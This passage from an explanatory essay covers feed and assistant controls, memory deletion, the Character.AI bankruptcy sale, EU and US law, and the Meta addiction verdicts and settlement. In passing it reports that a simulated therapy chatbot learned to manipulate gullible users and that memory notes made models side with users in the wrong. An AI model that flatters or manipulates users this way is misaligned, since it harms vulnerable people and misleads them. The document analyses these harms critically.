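All the safeguards described so far depend on a company deciding to adopt them. A user who doubts the company's judgement can use the controls it gives her or turn to the law.

### Buttons that half work

Most feeds have a button for rejecting an item. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or no signal in the control group. Mozilla then estimated how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos:

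| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend this channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that it did not intend the buttons to block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This is partly reasonable, since a person may dislike one video about diets and still want to see others. But the button has so little effect that "not interested" is an odd label for it.

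These figures are old, and YouTube may have improved its buttons since. Carroll and colleagues, reviewing later work, say that people rarely use such controls and still often feel they have little say over their feeds. The button in Shirali's model made an algorithm easier to steer, but such a button helps only if the system responds to it and users remember to press it, and they see it mostly when they are scrolling impulsively.

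### Steering a feed in plain language

CTRL-Rec, which Carroll and colleagues built in 2025, lets people type what they want, such as "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". It adds one term to the usual ranking score:

new score = usual score + w × how well the item fits the request

Asking a language model to judge the fit of every item would be far too slow for a platform with billions of them. The team therefore had a language model make 220,000 such judgements in advance, about invented requests and real films. They used these to train two smaller models, one that turns a request into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists together approximates the language model's judgement. The system can prepare the films' lists beforehand, so each new request needs only one run of a language model.

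The researchers tried it on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus CTRL-Rec:

| | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
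| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for films marked "interested". People also found that typing requests took about as much effort as using the filters alone.

An eight-minute test with nineteen film enthusiasts can't show whether engagement would hold up on a real platform or whether anybody would still be typing requests in a month. The team also set w at 0.995, which seems to have left very little weight for past behaviour, so the system they tested was closer to a good search engine than to a feed that balances requests with past behaviour. A platform would choose its own w, perhaps by A/B test, and could set it so low that typed requests had almost no effect.

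A standing request is still better than a button, because a user can make it while she is thinking clearly and it then applies when she isn't. She might ask, for example, to see no politics after eight in the evening. Assistants already take such requests, so their makers have to decide how much weight to give a request like "be blunt with me" when the user's own thumbs-up ratings favour gentle replies.

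### Seeing and deleting what an assistant remembers

By early 2026, the three best-known assistants offered similar controls over memory:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can inspect | A list of saved memories, though not everything it draws from past chats | A written summary she can edit | Saved facts and instructions, and a log of past chats |
| Switching memory off | Separate switches for saved memories and past chats | Pause it, or reset it to erase everything | A switch for using past chats |
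| A conversation outside memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

Few feeds let people read, in words, what the system has concluded about them, and those who can read it may not spot a problem. Short profiles with harmless-looking notes like "values encouragement" made several models much more likely to side with users who were in the wrong. Anyone asking an assistant to judge a quarrel with her sister therefore has good reason to use a temporary chat.

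Deleting data can also take more than one step. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a conversation did not delete a saved memory that came from it. A court can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. For several months in 2025, an order in a copyright case brought by the New York Times required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

These controls govern what an assistant knows about one person, not the habits it learned from everybody. A separate setting usually lets users keep future conversations out of training, but they still get a model shaped by other people's ratings.

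Deleting a conversation doesn't change a shared model that has already been trained on it. In the news site's simple log, a reader could withdraw her click on the challenger, and the challenger's record would go from 8 clicks in 100 showings to 7 in 99. Engineers can't subtract one person's contribution from a language model this way, because each training step adjusts millions or billions of numbers, starting from the values left by the previous step. The company could retrain the model without that person's data, which is expensive, or try "unlearning" methods, which suppress particular information but often leave traces that researchers can recover. Asking users for permission before training protects them better, because the effects of their data are hard to remove afterwards.

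### When the company is for sale

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), KQED asked what would happen to millions of private conversations. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argues that its privacy policy permits it to transfer them. Thirty-nine states and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one.

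In November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million for its consumer app and user data. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge let the bid go forward on condition that the company name the bid's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. State attorneys general say the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. At that count, the bid comes to less than 50 cents per account, including the app. Forty-two attorneys general oppose the sale, and the company was still seeking a buyer on 2 December.

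The records include locations and "risk scores" as well as conversations, according to a follow-up by Harrison Dupré. If those scores mark users in distress, the buyer would get a list of vulnerable people. An assistant's maker could reduce this danger by storing its notes about the user on her device, or by promising in its terms that no buyer will get them unless she consents again.

### What European law forbids

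The European Union's AI Act comes closest to outlawing what the simulated therapy chatbot learned to do to gullible users. Two bans in its Article 5, in force since February 2025, apply to assistants and recommenders alike:

| | Manipulation | Taking advantage of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Uses a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
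| Effect on the person | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts behaviour |
| Harm | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely |

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, and the harm can build up over time. Both points matter for systems that learn, because they can learn to flatter lonely people without anyone writing a rule that tells them to.

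But the thresholds are high. An assistant that encouraged a real pharmacist to steal medicines would probably meet the harm test. One that made 100 million people slightly too pleased with their business plans probably would not, because the ban covers significant harm to a person or group, not small harms added up across many people. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" is also hard to apply to an algorithm that merely repeats whatever earned a thumbs-up.

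The list of vulnerabilities includes poverty and old age but not loneliness, grief or a bad night. A case involving addiction would be covered only if the addiction counted as a disability or the case fit the ban on manipulation. A regulator would also need to show that the system distorted somebody's behaviour, which is hard without a comparison between groups that only the company can run.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These larger platforms must assess and reduce the serious risks their recommenders create, including risks to mental health and to minors. Any platform open to minors must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security,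 and may not show them ads based on profiling.

An Amsterdam court strengthened the duty to offer a choice in October 2025, when it ruled at first instance that Facebook and Instagram must remember when a user has picked a feed without profiling, instead of switching her back. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the recommender itself.

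The Digital Services Act fits assistants poorly because it mainly regulates services that spread or search other people's content. It may cover a chatbot's web search, but probably not a long private conversation about a marriage.

### Feeds and companions in California and New York

California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors a feed that selects posts using information about them or their device, unless a parent agrees. The law makes some exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user chose to follow. It has so far applied to users a platform knows are minors, but from January 2027 platforms must treat all users as minors unless the platform has reasonably determined that they are not.

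Meta challenged the law in November 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) described Meta's feeds as the work of employees who write moderation policies and design algorithms to curate posts, which would make a feed something like a newspaper's front page. The judge disagreed and refused to block the law in August 2026. According to Stanciuc's summary of the ruling in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and not free speech.

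Recommenders reflect users less faithfully than the word "mirror" suggests. On X, posts that the algorithm promoted ran slightly against users' stated values, and the simulated recommenders changed the interests they were supposed to reflect. The mirror comparison may also be of little use against an assistant's maker, because an assistant writes new sentences, which look more like speech than a ranking does. However, in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage of the case.

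New York passed a similar ban on addictive feeds in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules her office proposed in September 2025.

Under both laws, the ban for minors covers exploration by a personalised bandit such as LinUCB but, oddly, not the crudest experiments, such as showing teenagers completely random videos, because these use no information about the user.

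The two states also regulate companion chatbots. New York's rules, which took effect in November 2025, require operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes a similar duty on suicidal thoughts and adds protections for minors, including reminders every three hours to take a break. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, which may well include a general assistant with a warm manner and a good memory.

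An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. This requirement would have come close to regulating the reward used in training, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

### The verdicts against Meta

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. On 9 June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The award, $6 million according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, is trivial to either company, but the verdict showed that a jury would hold them responsible for how they designed their platforms.

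The New Mexico case was larger and rested on a different claim, that Meta had misled people about the risks. The jury had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed, or would not have used them if they had been. It found 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

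The judge then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. The evidence included Meta's own documents as well as the internal research on body image. A 2020 presentation had a diagram with arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Another, from 2022, reported that 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly were on it at hours likely to displace sleep.

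The most disturbing evidence was a 2019 document on inappropriate contact with children, which reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that the system would make such introductions if it predicted they would lead to engagement. This strongly supports the view that the reward causes the harm, because the recommender was performing its task well.

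On 6 August 2026, the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and change its service for minors in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal. Later that month, it settled with most American states, ending a federal trial in Oakland that had started on 18 August. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a judge has approved the settlement.

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
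|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night | Limits on notifications | No use from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| "Like" counts | Hidden, unless a parent overrides this | Never shown |
| Recommendations | No suggesting a child's account to adults | An optional feed without personalisation |
| Oversight | The court | An independent auditor |

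The terms come from Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

Neither the New Mexico order nor the settlement changed how Meta ranks posts in its personalised feeds. The order removes one kind of recommendation, which matters a great deal to the children concerned, but otherwise leaves the algorithms alone. Huamani and Schuettler report that the judge did so because restricting only Meta's autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that also use them. The settlement handles this problem more cleverly. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls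 to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours.

A time limit doesn't change what the feed is rewarded for. During the two hours allowed, a feed that maximises minutes will still rank celebrity quarrels above the bicycle lesson. The optional feed could do more, since people in the 2020 trial used Facebook and Instagram less when their feeds were chronological. Its effect depends on how many teenagers choose it. GBH (2026) reports that Meta will have to prompt them with the option, which should help because people seldom look for such controls.

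The money is unlikely to change the reward either. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the payments, spread evenly, come to less than 1% of that revenue a year.

### If the science of addiction is wrong

Critics of these cases object that the courts have gone further than the research supports. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not list social media addiction. A 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The New Mexico judge relied partly on trends, such as a 16% rise between 2013 and 2023 in the share of high-school students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness.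 Such trends can have many causes, and the judge himself noted other proposed explanations, including poverty, gun violence and isolation.

The objection is strongest against rules on particular features. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features harm children most, and that the evidence for each one alone will be weaker because the features work together. Nobody has shown that two hours a day is the right limit, and hiding likes did little when Instagram tried it.

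This objection is weaker against the verdict on deception, because a company can mislead parents about known risks whether or not heavy use is an addiction in the medical sense. The case for limiting engagement rewards doesn't depend on the diagnosis either, since people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose to limit their own use.

The settlement could help resolve the dispute. If Meta introduced the time limits and the optional feed for randomly chosen teenagers a few months before everyone else their age, its auditor could measure how each change affected their sleep and mood. The terms California has published do not require such a test.

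### Which rules reach an assistant

Most of this law was written with feeds in mind, and much of it applies only to minors:

| Rule | What it reaches | Does it cover assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Serious harm from manipulation, whether it arose through exploration or the reward | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Disclosure, a choice of feed, and the risks of ranking | Perhaps their web search |
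| California and New York feed laws | Personalised ranking and personalised exploration for minors | No |
| California and New York companion laws | Disclosure and the response to a crisis | Yes, if they can act as companions |
| New Mexico order | Time, notifications and contact with adults | Only Meta's chatbots |
| Settlement with the states | Time, notifications and a choice of feed | No |

None of these rules limits how often a system may experiment on an adult, requires the company to ask first, or directly restricts what reward the company may use to train an adult's assistant. A company could therefore train on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025, without breaking any law in the table, unless someone was seriously harmed or the company neglected its duties to people in crisis.

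Legislators could fill part of this gap without deciding which reward is best. They could require the makers of large assistants to disclose which user reactions they train on, and to give an independent auditor the results of their long-term tests, with separate figures for vulnerable users. Meta has already agreed to an auditor with wide access to information about its feeds.
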